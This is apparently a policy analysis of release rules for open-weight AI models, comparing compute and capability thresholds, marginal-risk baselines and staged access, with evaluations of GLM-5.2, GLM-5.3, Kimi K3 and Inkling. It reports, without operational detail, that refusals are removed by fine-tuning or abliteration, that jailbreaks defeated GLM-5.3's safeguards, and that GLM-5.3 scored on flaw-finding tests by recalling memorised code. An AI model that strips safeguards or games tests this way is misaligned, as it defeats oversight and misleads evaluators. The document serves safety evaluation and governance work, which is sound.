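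The $10 million threshold is higher than any seven-figure budget, so a run like the one OpenAI imagined for its adversary would have left responsibility with the original developer. The bill would not have covered gpt-oss itself, whose training run cost about $4.2 million.

The European Union uses a proportion instead of a fixed amount. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

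If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed substitute applies. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, it is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the systemic-risk category. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its compute threshold but that it had not committed to doing so.

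A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on all the duties of that category. The Commission reasons that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

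The guidelines could plausibly be read as requiring the original provider to foresee the effects of every smaller modification, because nobody else becomes the provider below the threshold, but they don't state this. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It also confirms that providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial tests and reduce the risks of their use, even if the models are open source. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

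The one-third test applies only to anyone other than the original provider. The law firm Orrick explains that when the original provider trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model, so the provider can't avoid its duties by retraining.

For the smallest models that SB 1047 covered, the two thresholds are almost the same, at 3 × 10^25 operations in California and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the EU. The gap grows with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, California's threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^25, while the EU's would be more than ten times higher.

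Neither line is a good choice for B. A third of gpt-oss-120b's training compute would cost about $1.4 million, so an adversary with a seven-figure budget could go well past it. A criminal who did so would ignore the legal duties that followed. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since removing refusals takes very little of it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Such a measure is closer to what the threshold rule needs.

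### Objections

The rule can block a model that adds nothing new. If an existing open model already reaches 46% after training, withholding another that also reaches 46% deprives users of a choice and barely hinders attackers. The usual reply is that a fixed threshold stays the same whatever other developers release. If each developer may match the last one, a single reckless release lowers the standard for everyone. Özcan and colleagues make a related criticism of the gpt-oss decision, calling its basis "a moving target".

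SB 1047 took a middle position. Its early draft covered harms that would be much harder to cause without a covered model, and the final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Both versions compared a model only with sources other than covered models, so a developer could cite what people could learn from libraries and search engines, but not a rival's equally dangerous model. This keeps one dangerous release from justifying the next, but it doesn't make withholding a redundant model any more useful. The objection to withholding it is strongest when the existing model has gone through the same training and reached the same ceiling, but developers rarely check whether it has.

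A more practical worry is that the rule puts the developers who test most thoroughly at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have identical models like the one in the table. One spends tens of dollars on the test, finds a ceiling of 22% and releases its model. The other spends millions, finds 46% and has to withhold its model. The less careful company then gets the users. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

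SB 1047 would have made careful testing part of a developer's legal defence. Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality and rigour of its testing, and developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. A voluntary rule lacks this legal pressure, but it could still set the same training budget and method for every developer, or assume a large training gap for any model whose developer hasn't measured one. Under the second option, a developer could gain by testing, because a good measurement might show a smaller gap.

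The rule also leaves out what defenders gain from open models. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can inspect and adapt them and run them on their own machines, which speeds up the teams' response and makes them less dependent on a few closed providers. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) supports part of this claim. It compares 26 models, 19 of them open-weight, on CTI-REALM, a benchmark for cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Given enough turns to finish, the two best open models matched or beat the two strongest closed models, and one of the open models cost less than a tenth as much. The result suggests that open models are good value for some defensive work. It can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers, and according to the threat-profiling paper, open weights favour attackers.

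T can take defences into account. Tse and colleagues would allow more capable models where society can better absorb the harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one place or year and not in another. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders, a model that helped design a virus would be less dangerous, and T for biology could rise. Benefits such as privacy, research and competition are harder to include because they don't affect how dangerous a given capability is, so a developer would have to weigh them separately.

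How much this matters depends on how fast open models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues, even small open models could reach the High level. With T fixed, the rule would then block the release of one class of open model after another, including those that small companies and universities can afford to run. Supporters might accept that as correct for dangerous models. The alternatives are safeguards that keep C(B) down or stronger public defences that justify a higher T, and neither is in place yet.

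Finally, T is a judgement that a committee may make, even when a developer spends millions measuring C(B). Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across their four considerations instead of a separate test for each, so two careful groups could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards because developers currently decide alone.

The baseline rule has the same problem, because somebody still has to decide how large an advance over existing models is too much. A developer can make that judgement easier to challenge by starting with the harm, as SB 1047 did with its $500 million figure, and then explaining why a score is evidence that a model could cause it. Critics could then dispute the link between the score and the harm, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

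## Comparing the model with open agents that already exist

The threshold rule can stop a release that would give attackers nothing new. Developers can avoid this with the baseline rule, which limits marginal risk instead of total risk.

### How the rule works

A developer who follows the baseline rule goes through five steps:

1. Choose a dangerous field and a set of tasks that test ability in it.
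2. Choose the baseline O, the score of the best existing open agent on those tasks.
3. State a margin *m*, the largest improvement over O that the developer will accept.
4. Train the new model within the budget B and record its best score as C(B).
5. Release the weights if C(B) − O is no more than *m*.

If O is 40% and *m* is 3 points, a model that reaches 42% after training passes and one that reaches 47% fails, whether or not a committee would call either score dangerous.

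### The case for it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) presented a framework for marginal risk, and NTIA based its report of the same year on that idea. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Most commenters agreed, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

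A risk had to meet three conditions before NTIA would count it as marginal:

- Open models must pose more of it than closed models do.
- Large, potentially dangerous models must pose more of it than smaller AI models and ordinary technologies such as search engines.
- Future open models must pose more of it than those already released.

The third condition is closest to the baseline rule. NTIA included it because a restriction works best on models that have not yet been released.

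Developers also need to know less to apply this rule than to apply a threshold. To set T, a developer has to show that a certain score means a model could cause a certain harm, which isn't necessary when comparing two models. If the new model is no better than the old one at any relevant task, and no easier to use, it can't do much harm that the old one couldn't. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the general point that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk.

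NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that developers should manage the risks of both. It also found that most evidence came from models that were already public, which is of little help in predicting what a future release would add. Training a model and testing it before release partly fills that gap.

### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

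In July 2026 the US company Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, with 276 billion. Neither was among the most capable models of the time. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company therefore asked mainly whether the releases would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models.

The company began with its own tests, which covered the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge. The tests also covered requests for harmful content, misbehaviour in agent tasks, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company found both models in line with other open-weight models in every test area.

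Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules on misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and the weapons fields.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was under test.

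Finally, Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes testing versions with their refusals suppressed, which gives the middle score between S and C(B). From all this evidence, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

The model card reports only general benchmarks and refusal tests, with no scores for hacking, weapons or loss of control. It also doesn't specify how many points would count as "material". On FORTRESS, a test with adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78.0%, higher than all five open models in the comparison. This is a good result for the released model, but it doesn't help much in estimating the worst case.

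The general benchmarks give some indirect support to the company's conclusion. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 54.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had released a month earlier, scored 82.7% and 62.1%. Further training would have to add about 19 points on the first test and 8 on the second just to match GLM-5.2 as released. Surge AI's training of Kimi K2.7 Code added 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench 3 and 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Gains of that size would not have closed either gap, although they came from a different model and, for Terminal-Bench, a different version of the test.

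Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in these respects. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model beat Inkling on several agent tests, including Toolathlon, where it scored 54.4% against 45.5%. Its compressed version runs on one Nvidia B300 processor, while Inkling's needs four. Comparing scores alone would miss most of what the smaller model offers a user with little hardware.

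### Rivals as shipped or rivals with the same training

An evaluator who has trained the new model must decide whether to train its rivals too. Suppose a chat assistant scores 20% on a set of agent tasks as shipped and 44% after training. The best open rival scores 40% as shipped and 46% after the same training. With a margin of 3 points, the verdict depends on the comparison:

| New model | Rival | Difference | Verdict |
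|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped, 20% | As shipped, 40% | −20 | Release |
| Trained, 44% | As shipped, 40% | +4 | Withhold |
| Trained, 44% | Trained, 46% | −2 | Release |

Comparing both models as shipped gives the right answer here only by luck. If the rival's developer had already trained it so thoroughly as an agent that further training did nothing for it, the new model would add 4 points and should fail, but the as-shipped comparison would still approve it by a wide margin. A model released as an assistant is the most likely to be wrongly approved, because its shipped score is furthest below what it could reach with further training.

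Training only the new model, as OpenAI mostly did with gpt-oss, errs in the other direction and overstates what the release would add.

Giving both models the same training is the fairest comparison for an attacker who can do that training, because they could start from the rival instead. It is less suitable for someone who only downloads finished models, because they can't use a trained rival that nobody has published. For them, the baseline is the best version already available, and the new model's contribution is any better version that would soon appear after its release.

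Giving each serious rival the same further training as the new model is expensive, because the evaluator has to repeat the costliest step each time. But the rivals' weights are public, so a government body could measure once how capable further training can make them and share the results with every developer.

### What evaluators have measured

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish detailed tests of open models, but neither has yet measured ceilings in this way.

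CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, finished on 8 July 2026, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cybersecurity skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI used two main cyber tests. ExploitBench supplies 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how far a model gets from a crash towards full control. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The table shows the scores with their standard errors.

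| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2's scores are for the model as shipped. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, but left the model's refusal training in place and did no further training. Refusals probably made little difference, because the model never refused in a separate check on 10 ExploitBench tasks. The effect of training the model further as a hacking agent is unknown.

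These standard errors are large for a rule with a 3-point margin. If two models each have a standard error of 2.9 points on CTF-Archive, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2.9² + 2.9²), or about 4.1 points. An evaluator could not reliably tell a model that adds nothing from one that adds 5 points. ExploitBench is more precise, but its scores depend on the set-up. In a second assessment later in July, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on it, 2.6 points more than in the first, a difference almost as large as the margin.

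Percentage points are also a poor unit for a margin, since going from 1% to 4% is a much bigger change than going from 50% to 53%. CAISI combines its benchmarks on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so the difference between two success rates is 400 · log₁₀ of the ratio of their odds. On that scale, going from 1% to 4% is a gain of about 246 points, while going from 50% to 53% is a gain of about 21. A margin on a scale like this would apply more evenly to weak and strong models.

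AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the baseline as a delay, by matching open models with closed ones that performed similarly and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

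The overall lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep working effectively through a long task. This matters for the training gap because general agent training could fix the second problem. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

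The best open score rose again within weeks. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models averaged step 28.5. With GLM-5.2 as the baseline and a 3-point margin, Kimi K3 would have exceeded the rule's limit by 5 points before any further training. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, a model scoring 35% would have passed.

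Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, compares it with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April and released only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 in 410, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but other evaluators also rank GLM-5.3 first among open models. It leads the open models on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though with a longer lag than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

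GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 multi-stage attacks in a test by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs its researchers examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Newer models may have seen more of the public code used in such tests, so a newer model can score higher than an older one because of memory rather than greater skill.

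### Open rivals, closed rivals or no AI at all

Comparing a model with closed rivals instead of open ones can change the result far more than any of these measurement errors. For example, a hypothetical open model that reaches 38% on ExploitBench after training would add nearly 17 points over GLM-5.2, which scores 21.4%, but nothing over Claude Opus 4.8.

The argument for including closed models is that attackers can use them too. But CAISI measured their maximum capability with system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't do, so 38.1% overstates what an attacker could get from Opus 4.8. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the baseline for a closed model should be the score an attacker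 can reach with its safeguards on, which few evaluators publish.

Models with similar skills can also differ in price. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are list prices, and the cost of running the open models elsewhere may differ. An open model that is only as skilled as a closed one could still let an attacker make many more attempts for the same money, with no company monitoring the requests.

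Evaluators could also use a world without modern AI as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible baselines, including human performance and the company's own previous model.

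A pre-AI baseline shows how much AI has added in total, while a post-AI baseline shows how much one release adds. The total is harder to measure because pre-AI tools such as search engines can't be scored on ExploitBench, so an evaluator would have to give the same tasks to people with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, seems to mean this kind of comparison when it says safety policies are especially useful where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

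Critics object to the post-AI version in particular. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers with a badly secured laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It argues that counting only the added risk gives developers an excuse to carry on.

If two developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 96%. A third, equally dangerous developer raises it to 99.2%, a marginal risk of only 3.2 points. The 3.2-point figure is correct for the third developer deciding alone, but it would badly mislead a regulator deciding about all three.

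According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies already apply this reasoning in their safety frameworks, which allow them to weaken their own protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

### Lighter checks for models behind the frontier

Baselines can also determine how much testing a model gets. Tse and colleagues recommend basing this on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them should go through standard tests with shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

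This saves small developers from paying for tests that would almost certainly find nothing. But a developer must know roughly how capable a model is before choosing how carefully to measure it. An assistant that looks well below the frontier as shipped would qualify for the lightest checks, which are the least likely to reveal a large training gap. The tiers that Tse and colleagues propose work only if the lowest one also includes some version of their worst-case fine-tuning test.

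They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change to a model's training, tools or agent abilities. That would catch some gaps that the developer creates, such as by turning an assistant into an agent, but not changes that other people make after downloading the weights.

A model's distance from the frontier can also change while its abilities stay the same. A model that equalled the best closed systems in February could be well below them by June, after stronger closed models came out, and would then qualify for lighter checks. If attackers can't get access to the new closed models, releasing it is almost as risky as before.

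### Small steps that add up

Every release that beats the baseline raises it, so a series of models can each pass the test and together move the baseline far above where it started. Suppose the best open agent scores 40%, the margin is 3 points and a committee has judged 50% to be the dangerous level. Four developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points above the previous best. The last two columns show how each model would fare under two possible remedies, a baseline fixed at 40% and an absolute cap of 50%.

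| Release | Trained ceiling | Current baseline | Added | Current baseline only | Baseline fixed at 40% | Current baseline plus cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 40% | 3 | Release | Release | Release |
| Second | 46% | 43% | 3 | Release | Withhold | Release |
| Third | 49% | 46% | 3 | Release | Withhold | Release |
| Fourth | 52% | 49% | 3 | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

If the rule uses only the current baseline, open models pass the dangerous level at the fourth release, even though no developer has broken it. In general, *n* releases that each use the full margin raise the baseline from O to O + *n* · *m*. A smaller margin only delays the crossing, and a margin of 1 point would delay it to the eleventh release.

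Developers could also split a large advance into smaller releases. If the rule allows a 3-point margin over the baseline, a model that beats it by 8 points, as Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, would fail. The company could publish two weaker versions first, each within 3 points of the last, and then pass with the full model.

Wallace and colleagues warned of this drift when they tested gpt-oss. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same criticism of post-AI baselines in general, because each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

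Fixing the baseline stops the drift, but it also turns the rule into a threshold. Requiring C(B) − 40 to be at most 3 is the same as requiring C(B) to be at most 43. The developer still has to justify that number, and the baseline rule was originally attractive because it avoided this. A fixed baseline also becomes less realistic each year, because it treats abilities that anyone can already download as if the new model had introduced them.

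A cap adds a fixed limit to the comparison with current models. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss had this form, with the High level as the cap. Like any threshold, a cap is weaker once another developer has exceeded it.

Another option is to update the baseline once a year instead of after every release. With the same numbers, no model could exceed 43% in the first year, 46% in the second or 49% in the third, however many developers published. Open models would not pass 50% until the fourth year, which would give defenders time to prepare. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser approach, periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed what the release threshold should be. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the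 total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

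## Restricting access first when the gap is large

Under the threshold and baseline rules, the developer either publishes the weights or withholds them. The staged-access rule adds steps in between, from access for vetted partners to a hosted service. The developer can reverse any of these steps by closing accounts or shutting down the service, as long as it holds the only copy of the weights.

### Why a large gap might call for steps

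A developer who ties staged access to the training gap would go through four steps:

1. Measure the shipped score S, then train the model within the budget B to estimate its ceiling.
2. Withhold the weights if the trained model reaches the threshold T.
3. Publish them if it stays below T and the gap is small.
4. If it stays below T but the gap is large, open access in stages and reconsider the weights after each one.

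When the gap is large, people who try the shipped model learn little about the modified versions that will circulate later. With a 2-point gap, they can tell roughly what those versions will be able to do, but with a 30-point gap, early users see a weak agent, and the only evidence about the strong one is the developer's own training run.

That evidence is also least reliable when the gap is large. Suppose the threshold T is 40% and an evaluator trains one model from 34% to 36% and another from 6% to 36%. The measured gaps are 2 and 30 points, and both models pass the threshold rule. If a better training recipe gained a third more in each case, the first model would reach about 36.7%, still below T, but the second would reach 46%.

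In general, if *g* is the measured gap and the real gain could be larger by a fraction *u*, the worst plausible ceiling is

S + (1 + *u*) · *g*

A developer could release a model in stages when its measured ceiling is below T but its worst plausible ceiling is at or above T. If *u* is one third, a model with a measured ceiling of 36% would qualify once its gap reached 12 points. The value of *u* is a guess, and errors may not grow in proportion to the gap. But larger gaps plausibly bring larger errors, because an evaluator can measure S directly and has to find the gain by experiment.

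The size of the gap is a poor trigger on its own. A model that goes from 1% to 11% has a gap of 10 points but is still far below a threshold of 40%. A developer who trains the model half-heartedly will also measure a small gap and could then skip the stages. The training budget and method therefore have to be fixed in advance, as under the threshold rule.

Defenders also need time to prepare, and a large gap gives them less warning. A security team that reads a weak agent's published scores has no reason to prepare for a strong one. AISI describes defenders using the most capable closed systems to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. An initial stage of restricted access can give defenders similar time to prepare for a single model's open release.

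### What the published proposals use as the trigger

Three published proposals would restrict access in steps, but none uses the size of the training gap as the trigger. Doing so would be a variant of these proposals.

Tse and colleagues sort models into zones by residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. In the green zone, that risk is broadly acceptable even for versions trained to cause harm, so the developer publishes the weights with normal documentation. In the red zone, the model crosses a red line, for example in cyber offence or biological threats, and the developer suspends or postpones the release until a re-evaluation.

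The yellow zone covers models whose risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by the sites that host models. For these models, Tse and colleagues suggest several kinds of restricted release:

- gradual release
- access for vetted researchers and auditors
- access for specific uses only
- a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights

In Tse and colleagues' companion framework for AI models in general, the yellow-zone measures are identity checks on users, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of how people deploy the model. They point out that all of these depend on controlling access, which the developer loses once it publishes the model. A yellow model is therefore safe to publish only if something else has reduced the risk, such as training data without the dangerous material or better public defences. They recommend reducing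 the risk in repeated rounds until it is acceptable, and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

Their framework does include a gap, but it applies before development starts. They want developers to estimate the "anticipated safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. Developers would use the estimate to decide how large to make the model and how much to invest in safety training. The release zones also account for uncertainty, because they ask developers to report wider margins on residual risk for open models than for hosted ones. A large training gap is one source of that uncertainty, so it could push a model from green to yellow even though it isn't a formal criterion.

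Thinking Machines proposes a looser principle, to choose at each step "the most open option the evidence supports". It describes a path from a hosted service for a few users, through monitored access for the public, to open weights. Each stage has its own purpose:

- Defenders get early access so that they can find weaknesses and patch them.
- Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model to build tools that detect and block attacks. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
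- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internals. Researchers discovered how easily refusals come off by studying open weights directly.
- The public gets monitored access so that the developer can see patterns of misuse before the controls disappear.

Hosted fine-tuning is the stage most relevant to the training gap. Customers train the model with their own data and methods while the provider keeps the weights. They can get closer to the limit of what the model can do than they could by only sending it questions, and the provider can still monitor the training and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. The recommendation still makes sense, because a service that only answers questions would mostly show how the model behaves as shipped.

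Thinking Machines makes each further stage of release depend on what the developer learns about the model and whether the outside world is ready, so open weights are not guaranteed. The company had judged that Inkling would add no material risk beyond what existing open models already pose, so the stages matter mainly for stronger models. It says it has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage, how to account for uncertainty, what should halt progress, or how to measure readiness.

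Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of access in which models shown to be safer are released more openly. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeds a defined safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, as the medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank do with sensitive data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and the tests. They accept that some models may become too capable for any open tier.

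Letting people download the weights is a much bigger step than letting them into a sandbox, even if only verified researchers qualify. One leaked copy is enough to end the restriction, and the developer can't tell what a researcher has trained the model to do on a private machine.

| Proposal | What triggers restriction | Access while restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Residual risk and red lines, with allowance for uncertainty | Vetted researchers, specific uses or a hosted service |
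| Thinking Machines | What the evidence supports, and how ready defenders are | Hosted use and fine-tuning, first for vetted groups |
| Özcan and colleagues | Capability above a safety threshold | Verified downloads and sandboxes |
| Gap-trigger variant | Large measured gap with a ceiling below T | Any of these, preferably with hosted fine-tuning |

### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

As early as 2019, OpenAI released a language model, GPT-2, in stages. In February it announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared misuse such as fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could not take back the weights after any stage, so it controlled only when the strongest version came out.

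Z.AI took a different route with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the full-size model's weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company said it did so because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a level of capability triggered the delay. Z.AI had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, but wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the skill developed "faster than we expected". The model's score on ExploitBench was more than double that of GLM-5.2.

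Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Concordia AI is a sympathetic source because it wrote its framework with Z.AI. That framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

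#### Who got access first

Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the hosted service launched, and the weights came out once the safety work was complete. Their source is a statement Z.AI made on 14 August, before it had finished that work.

Press reports suggest that the restricted stage was narrower than this sequence implies. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available through Z.AI's coding products and API from 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month while the weights were still pending. So paying customers could apparently use the model during the two weeks, while Z.AI held back the weights and the most sensitive cyber functions. CNA's *China's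 Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company reserved those functions for verified users. Vetted partners may have tested the model before the announcement, which would reconcile these reports with the sequence above.

The delay also covered only part of the model family. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that Z.AI had already published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known vulnerabilities, and the model combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, the test took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

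#### The weights and the licence

Z.AI had promised to release the full weights about two weeks after the announcement, around 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, reports that they came out on 25 August. By 2 September, noze had counted about 94,000 downloads of the full model and 441,000 of Flash.

The full model's licence is close to the MIT licence, with one extra condition. A company that sells access to the model or lets customers fine-tune it must pass a Z.AI security review before commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition exempts companies that build the model into a specific product or only pass requests to someone else's server. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* also describes the review and the revenue limit.

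The condition could help because the largest cloud companies are well placed to screen requests and close abusive accounts. It does nothing about smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves, and attackers have no reason to respect it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. The condition may also have a commercial purpose, since it gives Z.AI a say over the rivals most able to undercut its own service.

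#### What the safety work changed

Z.AI told reporters that it had added several layers of protection. CNA lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would lose control over how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

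The model card does not report what the safety work found or changed. The scores it lists for three cyber tests match those Z.AI announced on 14 August. Either the work did not change the model's hacking skill, or Z.AI did not rerun the tests on the final version. If Z.AI only strengthened the model's refusals, both are partly true, because refusal training would not be expected to remove the skill.

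Kumari reports that the published model refused a direct malicious request in Anthropic's tests, whereas CAISI found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed help with developing exploits. These results come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that the safeguards improved, and they can't show whether Z.AI made any improvement during the delay.

Any such improvement was easy to undo. Anthropic edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration, and the model's refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests. Its scientific ability stayed broadly similar. Several developers published their own modified versions within days of the model's release.

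### Objections and replies

Staged access gives defenders time to fix flaws before the developer publishes the weights and loses all control over them. Critics can argue that this only postpones the problem, but a flaw that a company patches during a stage stays patched after the weights are out. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders gain less from a head start, though, if they can't repair the flaws in time.

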